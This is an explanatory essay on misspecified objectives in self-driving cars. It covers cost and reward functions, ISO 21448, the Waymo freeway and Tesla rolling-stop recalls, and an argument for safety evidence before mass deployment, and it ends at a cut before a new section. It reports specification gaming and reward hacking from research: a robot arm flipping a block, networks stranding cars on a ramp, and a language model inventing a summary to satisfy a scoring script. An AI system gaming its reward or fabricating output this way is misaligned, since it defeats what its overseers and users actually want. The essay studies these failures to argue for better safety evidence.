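# Misinterpreted objectives in self-driving cars and the evidence needed to show they are safe

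## How self-driving cars decide, and the argument for proving them safe first

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake in traffic with little or no help from a human. Engineers began testing such cars in the 1950s, and since 2020 the public in a few cities has been able to hail a taxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

The software in these cars works towards an objective, which is whatever its engineers built or trained it to achieve. An objective can take the form of a formula, a set of rules or a large store of recorded human driving. In every form it stands in for a goal that is much harder to write down, roughly "get the passenger there safely and legally without endangering anyone else". Pursuing the objective achieves that goal on an ordinary street, but in unusual traffic a car can carry out its objective exactly and still do something that neither its designers nor the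 public wanted. This is called a misinterpreted objective, although "misinterpreted" is a loose word for it, because the software does what its engineers specified and the specification is wrong.

### Passing a double-parked van

Suppose a driverless taxi is on a city street with one lane in each direction. A delivery van has stopped in the taxi's lane with its hazard lights flashing, and the taxi must cross the centre line into the path of oncoming traffic to get past.

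The car first senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses). Software turns the signals into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. Many robotaxis also carry a detailed map, which helps the software work out exactly where in the lane the car is. For this street, the list might contain a stationary van 30 metres ahead, a pedestrian beside its rear doors and an oncoming car 120 metres away.

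Prediction software then estimates what each of them will do over the next several seconds, usually as a few possible futures, each with a probability. The pedestrian is probably a courier who will stay by the doors, but might step into the road. The van matters most. The taxi should pass it if it has stopped to unload, but wait if it is the last vehicle in a queue for a red light. The two situations can look much the same from 30 metres back.

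Next the planner draws up candidate paths: wait behind the van, edge out for a better view, pass slowly with a metre to spare. It throws out any path that breaks a hard limit, such as leaving the road, and scores the others. Many planners score with a cost function, a formula that adds up the things engineers want the car to avoid, and the path with the lowest total wins. A toy version, with invented numbers, might be:

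cost = 1 × (seconds of delay) + 3 × (seconds over the centre line) + 10,000,000 × (probability of a collision)

If the van will stay for a minute, waiting carries a penalty of 60 points. Passing takes 2 seconds of delay, 4 seconds over the line and a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, for a penalty of 2 + 12 + 10 = 24, so the taxi passes. If the oncoming car is near enough to raise the chance of a collision to one in 100,000, the penalty for passing rises to 114 and the taxi waits. Both choices are sensible. But if the penalty for crossing the line were 20 points a second instead of 3, passing on the clear road would carry a penalty of 92, and the taxi would wait behind the van for the full minute. Either line-crossing penalty could look reasonable to an engineer. The formula also has no term for an ambulance coming up behind, so it adds no penalty for blocking one.

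Control software turns the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects for conditions like a wet road. The cycle repeats several times a second, so the car can still brake hard partway through a pass if the courier steps out.

Engineers call a system with these separate stages modular. This design is convenient because people can inspect what each stage passes to the next. If the taxi pulls out around a queue of waiting cars, an engineer can check whether the software mistook the queue for parked vehicles or recognised it and chose to pass anyway. The drawback is that information is lost between stages. If the object list describes a van only as stationary, the planner cannot use the fact that the van's driver has just climbed back in. In a system trained end to end, a single neural network (software whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of numerical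 settings during training) takes in the sensor data and puts out a path or the steering commands themselves. Small cues can then influence the outcome even if nobody thought to list them, but engineers cannot look up the penalty for crossing a centre line, because nobody set one. Real systems mix the two designs. Modular ones use neural networks inside most of their stages, and developers often put hand-written checks around an end-to-end network.

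### Where the objective gets in

The rider supplies part of the car's objective by typing in a destination. The address leaves out nearly everything a human taxi driver would take for granted. For example, a passenger who asks to reach the airport as fast as possible still expects the driver to drive safely. A robotaxi's software never works from the address alone, so the developer has to supply the rest of the objective.

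Engineers write some of the car's instructions as explicit rules. To program "Do not cross a solid centre line except to pass an obstruction", they have to define an obstruction, which is harder than it seems. Counting any vehicle that has stood still for ten seconds would include cars queuing at a long red light, while counting only vehicles with their hazard lights on would miss the vans of the many delivery drivers who never use them. The car follows whichever definition the engineers choose, not the wording of the traffic code.

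Engineers also express objectives as numbers. In the van example, the planner uses a cost function on the road each time it compares paths. A reward function is a formula used earlier, during training, to score the software's behaviour, often over millions of simulated trips. Training adjusts the software until it scores highly. Engineers can read a mistaken cost in the finished car's software, but they have to infer a mistaken reward from how the car behaves, because training has built its effects into the settings of a neural network.

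Developers can also train software to reproduce what human drivers did in recorded situations, which is called imitation learning. People often drive past double-parked vans, so the recordings contain many good examples of how much room to leave and when to wait. They also include drivers who speed or squeeze past couriers, and training does not by itself separate good habits from bad ones. The objective "drive as these people drove" gives very little guidance in situations that rarely appear in the recordings.

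One car can combine all of these. A rider's address sets the route, a network trained on human driving generates several paths, a cost function ranks them, and a written rule excludes one. The designers may have thought carefully about each part and still have no clear idea what the car will do when it is behind a van in the rain and a police officer is waving traffic through.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

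A wrong objective matters less when a human can override the car. Many new cars offer driver assistance, which can steer and control speed while a human watches the road and stays responsible. SAE International, an engineering standards body, calls this Level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5. Tesla sells a Level 2 system under the name "Full Self-Driving", so a product's name is not a reliable sign of its level. If a car with driver assistance starts to pull out around the van into oncoming traffic, the person at the wheel can brake.

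An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all the driving within the conditions it was designed for, with no human expected to take over. Robotaxis are an example, at SAE's Level 4. (SAE also applies the term to Level 3, where the car drives itself but a human must take over on request.) A passenger in the back seat may be able to ask the car to pull over, but cannot correct a bad pass in the second or two it takes.

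Those conditions make up the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which the system is meant to work. For Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, the domain starts with a boundary on a map. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a Bloomberg breakdown that lists more than 1,200 cars in over 860 square kilometres in the San Francisco area, and a few dozen cars in 155 square kilometres in Denver. The domain also limits which types of road the cars can use. Scripps News reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that Waymo had opened freeways to its driverless cars in only five of its operating areas before it suspended freeway rides everywhere in November 2026, when California barred them over repeated incursions into construction zones. Such a domain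 keeps a car off whole classes of road, but it does much less about unusual events on the roads that remain, such as a flood or a parade.

When the software cannot choose a course, it can send a request to remote assistance staff, who answer questions from the software or suggest a course while the car continues to steer and brake itself. If the car hesitates behind the van, a remote worker might look at the camera images, confirm that the van is parked and approve a path around it. Remote assistance helps a great deal with hesitation but far less with a misinterpreted objective, because a car whose formula strongly favours the wrong path may not send a request.

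Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). They serve 13 to 15 metropolitan areas, depending on the source. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts their driving at about 6 million driverless miles a week in late November and cites a company spokesperson's figure of over half a million weekly trips. Probably well over half of those trips are in California, where *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 a week for September. Tesla has carried passengers in driverless cars in Texas since 2025, but it had only 45 of its new Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, registered in the state when it launched them in Austin (L.A. Times, *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*). Amazon's Zoox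 has federal permission to charge for rides in Las Vegas. The other big fleets are Chinese. Baidu (2026) claims that its Apollo Go service is present in 30 cities, some of them still test sites, and drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September (wallstreet-online, *75 % mehr Umsatz*), though that count may include cars with staff aboard. All these fleets drive very little compared with ordinary traffic. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's current pace is about one mile for every ten thousand of those.

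### The argument

The case for asking for proof before these fleets grow much larger has five premises.

1. The objective built into a car differs somewhere from what people want.
2. The car acts on the built-in objective.
3. In some traffic situations the difference causes severe harm.
4. Every car with the same software repeats the mistake.
5. Nobody can assume that a developer's ordinary testing will find it.

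Evidence that driverless cars are safe should therefore come before wholesale deployment, meaning their general use in very large numbers, beyond limited areas and closely watched fleets.

The first premise requires only one gap between the objective and the intention behind it, and the difficulty of defining an obstruction suggests that such gaps are common. The second is close to a description of how software works, though written vetoes and remote staff can stop some bad choices before the car acts on them. The argument depends much more on the third. Many gaps lead to nothing worse than a taxi waiting behind a van, and someone could fully accept the first two premises while holding that the dangerous cases are too rare to matter.

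Because of the fourth premise, a fault's rarity offers little reassurance. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less separately, but a fleet-wide error is one software mistake that every car running the same version will repeat in the same situation. Suppose a single car would meet a certain situation once in 10,000 years of driving. A fleet of 4,000 cars would meet it about once every two and a half years, and its developer might well never have seen it. A million cars would meet it about twice a week. A small fleet can therefore drive for a long time without revealing a fault that a large fleet would encounter often. The advantage of shared software is that one good repair also reaches every car.

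Events in California bear on the last two premises. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same closed section of a freeway near Burlingame (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over construction zones (a recall is a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, here a software update). The state's regulator said that the November incidents came after corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. So several cars made the same error, and Waymo's process had not eliminated it even though Waymo knew what to look for. These events support the third premise less strongly, since Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing collided near Burlingame. It is also unclear whether the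 objective was at fault or the cars failed to recognise the closure.

Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also depends on a judgement about who should carry the burden of proof. In this argument the developer carries it, because the people at risk include pedestrians and other drivers who never agreed to the risk. The argument is compatible with limited services, which supply some of the required evidence. The main counter-argument is that human drivers already kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States alone, so if driverless cars are safer, waiting for proof also leads to deaths.

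## What counts as misinterpreting an objective

*Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an introductory page by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives an example of a misinterpreted objective. A passenger tells an obedient, intelligent car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The imaginary car works properly, sensing the road accurately and driving skilfully. But its only objective is speed, and the passenger took everything else for granted, including legal speeds and gentle corners.

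This is a misinterpreted objective. The term applies when either the designers or the public did not want the result, and the car chose the action because its objective ranked it above the alternatives. A better alternative must therefore have been available. If a child runs out from behind a van too late for any car to stop, the objective did not cause the collision. The taxi that waits a full minute behind a parked van because of an excessive penalty for crossing the line is a minor example of a misinterpreted objective.

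AI researchers use the more general term specification gaming for this. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of the roughly 60 examples they had collected, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward.

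*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) rated the evidence for specification gaming as strong, although most of the clear examples came from toy environments and none had been catastrophic. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested language models on eight kinds of task that they could score well on by doing something unintended. Every model did so at least some of the time in most of the eight. In one task, a file that should have contained an article was empty, and a model invented a summary in the format that the scoring script checked for. None of these systems drives a car, so the findings show that the problem is common in trained software but not how often it occurs on the road. "Gaming" is also a slightly misleading word for most driving cases, such as the taxi behind the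 van, where the fault is a number that is too high rather than a clever loophole.

### One bad pass, six explanations

Suppose a driverless taxi comes up behind five cars waiting at a red light, pulls into the oncoming lane and drives past them. If the software recognised the queue and passed it because the cost function penalises a minute of delay more heavily than a few seconds in the oncoming lane, the fault is a misinterpreted objective. But five other faults could produce the same manoeuvre.

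It could be a coding bug. Perhaps the engineers specified a heavy penalty for overtaking a queue and a programmer entered it with a minus sign. The specification is right, the code departs from it, and the repair is to make them match. (A typing error in a reward function is harder to classify, because training can then teach a network the wrong objective perfectly.)

A sensing error could explain why the car passed the five cars. If the object list wrongly described them as parked, passing them was a reasonable response.

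The fault could be a missing requirement. For example, the specification may not cover traffic lights that have lost power. This is the hardest fault to distinguish from a misinterpreted objective, because leaving something out is one way an objective goes wrong. Sometimes the omission leaves the car without guidance, and whether it stops, calls for help or carries on depends on details nobody thought about. That is only a missing requirement. But if the rest of the objective makes the car favour a harmful action, the omission has produced a misinterpreted objective. The van formula, which ignores ambulances, would be a case of this if it ranked waiting in an ambulance's path above every other option, as it may.

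The taxi could also be outside its operational design domain, for instance on a snow-covered road that its developer never meant it to use. The main fault is then that it was driving there. An unusual event can still be inside the domain, such as a parade on a mapped street in good weather, and a bad choice there may well come from the taxi's objective.

Finally, the car could have learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Suppose the reward function correctly penalised overtaking a queue, but the training streets contained parked cars and no queues. A network that learned to pass anything stationary would have scored as well as one that learned to distinguish parked cars from queues. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this kind of failure in a simulated 3D world. The software learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order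 while accompanied by an expert bot that already knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order, the software followed that bot too, steering skilfully around obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative.

To a bystander this looks the same as a misinterpreted objective, but engineers can tell the two apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward function from training. The reward function is wrong if the behaviour scores well, but if it scores badly, as in the sphere experiment, the reward function was right and the network learned something else. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly distinguishes incorrect specifications from specifications that fit more than one goal. An incorrect reward needs rewriting, while more varied training may correct a wrongly learned goal, as it did in another of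 the experiments by Shah and colleagues. The distinction doesn't matter to other road users, and the case for evidence before wholesale deployment covers both problems. There is much less evidence about wrongly learned goals, however, and Hadshar found the known examples sparse and open to interpretation.

### Two diagnostic questions

Investigators can narrow down the cause of a bad manoeuvre by asking whether the car would have acted well with perfect information about the scene. If the taxi would have stayed behind the queue had it correctly identified the cars as waiting, the fault was in sensing or prediction. If it would have passed them anyway, better cameras will not fix the problem. In cases like the Burlingame freeway closure, a car that failed to recognise the closure needs different repairs from one that recognised it and drove in.

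In a modular system, engineers can correct the object list by hand and rerun the planner to see what plan it produces. With an end-to-end network, they have to change the simulated scene, for example by making the queued vehicles' brake lights more obvious, and infer the cause from how the car's behaviour changes.

Another useful test is whether a better optimiser would have made the outcome worse. An optimiser is the part of the software that searches for the best-scoring option. Suppose the formula for the trip to the airport counts only minutes. A weak planner compares three ordinary routes and chooses one that takes 34 minutes. A better planner also varies the speed and finds a 26-minute trip at 100 mph. One that also considers running red lights and driving on the hard shoulder gets the time down to 21 minutes. (The numbers are invented.) Each improvement to the planner makes the ride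 worse even though the score gets better. If poor planning had caused the problem, improving the planner would have helped.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports a misinterpreted objective in simulated traffic. Neural networks controlled cars joining a highway from a ramp. The aim was to keep everyone's journey short, but the reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the highway slightly, but larger networks stopped them on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to make room, while the passengers on the ramp were stuck. The change came suddenly as the networks grew, so tests on the smaller ones would have given little warning.

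*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system that plans with a more accurate model of the world makes fewer incompetent mistakes, but may pursue the wrong goal more effectively if its reward is biased. So upgrading a car's sensors and prediction could reduce its ordinary errors while making its rare bad choices worse.

A "yes" to the optimiser question is strong evidence against the objective, but a "no" doesn't show that the objective is sound. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, and greater capability led to worse real results in only five. In the example of the taxi behind the van, waiting scores best under the excessive line penalty, so a perfect optimiser would wait too. For software trained to imitate people, improvement means copying human driving more closely, which makes results worse only where the humans drove badly.

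Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Their subject is superintelligent AI, and the second half of the result does not transfer to cars, because a car that steers at random at 40 mph is extremely dangerous. Both incompetence and a wrong objective can make a car kill people, so investigators need to examine the car's model of its surroundings as well as its optimiser.

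### What the engineering standards cover

The car industry draws a related distinction with two international standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which means avoiding unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed sensor or software that departs from its specification. According to a summary of the 2018 edition on Genorma, a catalogue of standards, it does not cover nominal performance, meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has failed. A manufacturer could therefore follow ISO 26262 carefully and still build a car that reliably does the wrong thing.

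ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed, because the older series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" (ISO, 2022, Introduction). It traces these hazards to two sources. One is an insufficient specification, such as an incomplete rule for following distance that lets a car with adaptive cruise control drive too close to the vehicle ahead. The other is a performance limit, such as the range of a sensor. In either case, some condition on the road has to trigger the problem. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on the highway.

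Misinterpreted objectives therefore belong under ISO 21448, but so do many sensing errors and unwritten requirements. The standards separate broken systems from working ones, whereas the question about a perfect picture separates a false view of the road from a bad decision about how to drive on it. ISO acknowledges that an insufficient specification could be called a systematic fault, but says these problems need a separate standard because they need different measures.

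Neither approach treats the specification as the final standard for a car's behaviour. ISO 21448 defines unreasonable risk as risk that society finds morally unacceptable in the context, so a developer cannot show that a car's behaviour is acceptable just by showing that it followed the specification.

### Hard cases

In October 2020, Tesla released software that let some cars using a test version of its Full Self-Driving driver assistance roll through all-way stops, which are junctions with a stop sign on every approach. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, describes the function. A car rolled through only if the driver had switched the function on, the car was travelling below 5.6 mph with good visibility, every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less,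 and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise the car made a full stop. After two meetings with the regulator in January 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function, though it knew of no related crashes.

The software did what Tesla wanted, but rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most states, as Motor Authority pointed out. The rolling stop counts as a misinterpreted objective because the definition includes results that the public did not want. The law is a better record of what the public has asked for than people's habits, even though plenty of people roll through empty junctions themselves. In-house testing can miss such cases because a developer's tests usually check whether the car does what the developer intended, and this function would have passed them every time.

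A car that freezes in traffic is harder to judge. Stopping is often the right fallback, and ISO 21448 includes the idea of a minimal risk condition, a state that reduces risk when the car cannot finish its trip. Suppose a taxi has stopped in a junction, and moving off carries a one-in-50,000 chance of a collision. The toy formula from the van example deducts 200 points for that risk. A planner that looks 30 seconds ahead compares this with a 30-point penalty for waiting, so it waits. Half a minute later it makes the same comparison and waits again. After ten minutes the taxi has lost 600 points and still has not moved. A planner that looked ten minutes ahead would have moved off at the start, so the fault in this version is short-sighted planning, not the objective.

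Suppose that engineers switch off the delay penalty whenever the car is waiting for remote assistance, so that the penalty never pushes it into taking a risk. The car then receives no penalty for waiting, however long it waits and whoever is stuck behind it. Planning further ahead or having a perfect view of the junction would make no difference, so this freeze is a misinterpreted objective. A passenger could not tell it from the earlier freeze, or from that of a third taxi that mistook a plastic bag for a rock, so counting stopped cars reveals very little about how many have bad objectives.

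The last case is a car that drives at the legal limit of 65 mph while everyone around it does 75. This is a disagreement about policy rather than a misinterpreted objective. The designers wanted the car to obey the law, and it does. Other drivers may want it to keep up, and the difference in speed may create some danger of its own, so the public wants two incompatible things, and the software follows the one written into law. If this counted as a misinterpreted objective, so would any behaviour that annoys somebody. It would count if following the rule led to something almost nobody wanted, such as a car that refuses to go 2 mph over the limit for a moment to get out of a truck's way.

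Copying the speed of surrounding traffic would not avoid the problem. Fortune (2023) reported that American regulators pressed Tesla to recall nearly 363,000 cars, partly because the software did not always follow speed limits. A developer that deliberately programmed its cars to drive at 75 would be in much the same position as Tesla was with the rolling stop.

### Does the car understand anything?

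Whether software has misinterpreted an objective depends on which action the objective ranked highest and whether people wanted the result. This definition doesn't require the software to understand anything, though the word "misinterpret" can fairly be criticised for suggesting that it does, since a planner only adds up numbers. Shah and colleagues take the same approach to learned goals. They attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour fits that goal, without requiring any desire or internal representation. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain by saying that its goal is to hit a target, whether or not it experiences anything.

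Saying that a car "misinterpreted its objective" can shift the blame to the car, when somebody at the company chose the penalty or approved the training data. "Misspecified objective", the more common phrase in technical work, is better in this respect.

### Can a passenger give an open-ended command?

A more practical objection is that the airport example describes a car nobody can buy or hail. Passengers can give a real car a destination, but they cannot make speed its whole objective. This was still true of Waymo in the summer of 2026, even after it added Google's Gemini assistant to its new Ojai robotaxis. Gangwar (2026), in *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration*, reports that riders can ask Gemini to change the music or temperature, describe a landmark or pull the car over. It cannot control the car's movement or route. It also runs completely separately from the driving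 software, according to Digital Trends' *Waymo wants your next robotaxi ride to feel less like a taxi*, so telling Gemini to hurry does not change how the car drives.

Tesla is trying to let drivers give its cars more specific instructions. Its cars have had the chatbot Grok since mid-2025, and drivers can use it to set a destination. The driving software also offers a few choices of where to stop, such as a car park, the street or a garage. In June 2026 a Tesla owner asked to be able to tell Grok to turn right here, drop her at the entrance or park far away. Elon Musk replied that this would arrive in about three months, according to Clubic's *Grok s'apprête à prendre davantage de place dans les Tesla*. Another driver wanted to direct the car to a white house just past an SUV, and Tesla's head of AI answered that the company was working on it (Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips*). It is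 unclear whether Tesla delivered the feature Musk promised on time.

The objection is right about the example, at least for these cars in mid-2026, but the problem remains because the developer's part of the objective can go wrong in the same way. The toy cost function's penalty for each second of delay is a version of "as fast as possible", and the other terms are there to limit its effect. If one of those terms is missing or too small, the car can drive badly even when the passenger has typed only an address.

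Spoken instructions would add another source of mistakes. "Drop me at the entrance" could send a car into a fire lane. The potential harm depends on what an instruction can change. If it can only select a stopping place, and the usual limits still apply, the car can reject the fire lane and stop nearby. If "hurry" can increase the penalty for delay, the passenger is changing the objective itself, and the airport example becomes much more realistic.

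## Objectives written by engineers: rewards, costs and traffic rules

The argument's first premise is that the objective built into a car differs somewhere from what people want. This premise is easiest to test on objectives that engineers write down, because anyone with the formula can work out which behaviour scores best without putting a car on the road. But robotaxi companies rarely publish their formulas, so most of the evidence comes from academic research.

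### Eight checks on published rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error to earn a high reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. The 19 included every such paper they could find from the top robotics and machine-learning venues, plus six from respected venues closer to the car industry. For ten arbitrarily chosen papers, they tried to reconstruct the whole reward function, usually by writing to the researchers. They then applied eight checks. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a fault, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

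| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Points for driving habits instead of outcomes | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Preference order | A crash scores better than staying parked | 7 of 9 |
| Crash tolerance | Driving pays at crash rates far above those of people | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Trained software has a bad habit that the reward encourages | One mild case |
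| Missing outcomes | Something people care about has no effect on the score | No count |
| Double counting | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | Researchers adjusted the reward until the software drove well | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the task | 9 of 10 |

Reward shaping means giving points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, so that the software learns faster. Any of these habits can be wrong in some situations. One reward deducted points for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, but none of the eight shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely had this guarantee.

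For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the crash a higher score. (The tenth came from a simulation in which collisions seemed to be impossible.) One of the seven was the reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, which gives about one point per metre. Knox and colleagues calculated that a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route would earn 501 points, while staying parked would earn none. On their reading of the formula, it deducted 0.00002 points for wrecking the car and 2 for leaving the lane.

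The third check is how often a car could crash before staying parked would score better. One of the two rewards that passed the parked-car check, for crossing a junction, gave 1 point for getting across and deducted 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A four-second crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway through scores −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second time limit scores −1. Driving therefore scores better than waiting as long as the car crashes less than about once for every five successful crossings. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed about once per kilometre. That is 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

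These figures are rough. Knox and colleagues often had to assume a one-kilometre route, and one of the rewards was for a racing game. But the rewards missed human standards by factors of thousands, far more than these assumptions could explain. A low crash penalty makes the trained car give up safety for small savings in time. The car won't necessarily crash as often as the figures imply, though, because avoiding a collision improves its score under almost any penalty.

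Trial and error may explain why such large faults survived. All eight research teams that described their methods had adjusted the formula until the trained car drove acceptably. This removes only the faults that show up in the test situations. That is probably why Knox and colleagues found only one mild loophole in how the trained cars drove (a racing car that stuck to the centre of the track instead of taking the fastest line), even though they found faults in nearly every formula. The survey therefore supports the fifth premise, about the limits of a developer's ordinary testing, as well as the first. It is weaker evidence about commercial robotaxis, whose developers have far more staff and may well have caught errors this basic.

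### The price of a collision

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for every metre driven, deducts 100 for each collision and gives 0 for staying parked. A kilometre of driving earns 1,000 points before deductions, so a car that has fewer than ten collisions per kilometre still scores higher than a parked one, even though the deduction for a collision is 100 times the reward for a metre.

Suppose the engineers want parking to score higher than driving whenever a car crashes more often than human drivers do. The American rate is about 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, or about one per 490 million metres. The crash penalty therefore has to be about 490 million points, nearly five million times the original.

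The size of the penalty matters whenever speed and risk conflict. Driving for a minute at 20 metres per second instead of 15 earns an extra 300 points. With a penalty of 100 per collision, driving faster raises the score even if it causes two more collisions. With a penalty of 490 million, it raises the expected score only if the added chance of a collision is below about one in 1.6 million.

Such a large penalty makes training harder. Software crashes constantly when it starts learning, so it may learn never to move because that gives the best score. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, but they left testing this to later research. A single penalty, even one set correctly for the average crash, would also count a scraped bumper the same as a dead pedestrian, so a realistic formula needs several penalties, and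 engineers have to set each one.

Some outcomes are also hard to express as points. The penalties for breaking the law, for example, include fines, hours in court and years in prison, with no obvious way to add them together. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money. American government agencies already do this for deaths, and the Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life.

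Measuring every outcome in dollars makes them comparable but doesn't guarantee a safe car. If a robotaxi ride is worth $2 a mile to everyone involved (an invented figure), the value of the rides exceeds the cost of the deaths as long as the car kills fewer than one person per 5.8 million miles. American traffic, with roughly 40,000 deaths in three trillion miles, kills about one person per 75 million miles. Adding the cost of injuries and repairs would narrow the gap, but a car much more dangerous than a human driver can still be worth running under a formula built only from prices. If the public wants cars at least as safe as human drivers, engineers have to add that as a separate requirement.

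### Stronger software and flawed rewards

In the merging experiment by Pan and colleagues, only the larger networks exploited the flawed reward by stopping cars on the ramp. The researchers also tried three other flawed rewards in simulated traffic. Making the penalty for acceleration too small did no harm, but making the penalty for lane changes too small or measuring speed only near the merge did. In both harmful cases, the real results again got worse suddenly at some network size.

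Giving the network more precise control had a similar effect to making it larger. When the researchers kept the network's size fixed but let it adjust a car's acceleration in finer steps, its score on the flawed reward stayed about the same while the real result got worse.

A developer could try to catch a flawed reward by checking that it goes up when the driving gets better by people's standards. In most of the tasks, which also included managing an epidemic and giving insulin, though not in the merging task, the flawed reward would have passed this check. It was strongly correlated with the true reward, even in cases where training then raised the flawed reward and lowered the true one. A developer could also compare new software with an older version that people trust. Pan and colleagues built three simple detectors that measured how far a network's actions differed from those of a trusted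 network. Each detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score about 50. Better detectors may exist by now, but these results give little reason to rely on simple ones.

The researchers put the flaws in deliberately, so the experiment cannot show how common such flaws are. It does show that a reward that caused no trouble in one generation of software needs checking again in the next.

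Later studies also used the merging task. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the car on the ramp again stopped indefinitely, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) used a version of the task to study a defence. Both studies trained a reference network to copy a standard model of human driving. Keeping new software close to such a reference should limit how far it can exploit a bad reward, but it also limits how far the software can improve and carries over any faults in the reference.

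### The case for simpler rewards

Several of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined added up five terms. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) argues for removing most of them. Its reward has one main term, the percentage of the route the car has completed. Breaking a minor rule, such as the speed limit, reduces the points the car earns at that moment by some factor. A collision or a red-light violation ends the trip and deducts one extra point.

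One advantage of the simpler reward is that a car can earn only 100 points in total, so it cannot go on collecting them forever. An older reward gave points for driving at an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light, so some of the cars trained on it learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red. The simpler reward also specifies only what to achieve, so mediocre hand-written driving rules cannot limit how good the car becomes. A completed route with no violations earns the most points and is also the best result by the benchmark's own standard.

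The simpler reward was harder to learn from at first. In CARLA, cars trained with it scored 21 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines route completion with violations, while cars trained with the older reward scored 34. When each training update used four times as much data, the score with the simpler reward rose to 38. The score with the older reward fell to 2 because its training got stuck producing cars that hardly drove. With much more training, cars using the simpler reward reached 64. A planner with hand-written rules still did better, at 73, although it received information about upcoming hazards that no real car would have. All the cars in these tests also had perfect information about their surroundings, so the scores measure only how well they chose what to do.

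The CaRL reward would nonetheless fail the parked-car check. A crash halfway along the route earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, and staying parked earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues keep the crash penalty small so that it does not discourage the software from moving early in training. Most of the points lost in a crash are therefore those for the rest of the route, so the loss shrinks as the trip goes on. A crash at the start loses 101 points, but a crash with one per cent of the route left loses only 2. At the start, taking a risk to save half a point raises the expected score if the chance of a collision is below about 0.5 per cent. With one per cent of the route left, the same risk raises the expected score at anything up to 25 per cent. This calculation counts every point equally, but training usually gives less weight to later points, which would change the figures.

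Knox and colleagues had already pointed out another problem with rewarding progress. A service that abandons every passenger halfway would score the same as one that cancels half its trips and completes the others. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second service.

Large-scale self-play makes the choice of reward even more important. In self-play, many copies of the driving software learn by sharing simulated roads. A short reward suits this method because nobody could write out good habits for every traffic situation that arises. But self-play can run without any recorded human driving to keep the software close to normal behaviour, and the other cars on the road have all learned from the same reward. If that reward leads them all to pass each other with 30 centimetres to spare, none of them will swerve in alarm as a human driver might.

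A short formula is at least easier to check than a long one. For example, one subtraction is enough to work out how the CaRL reward treats a crash.

### Treating the formula as evidence

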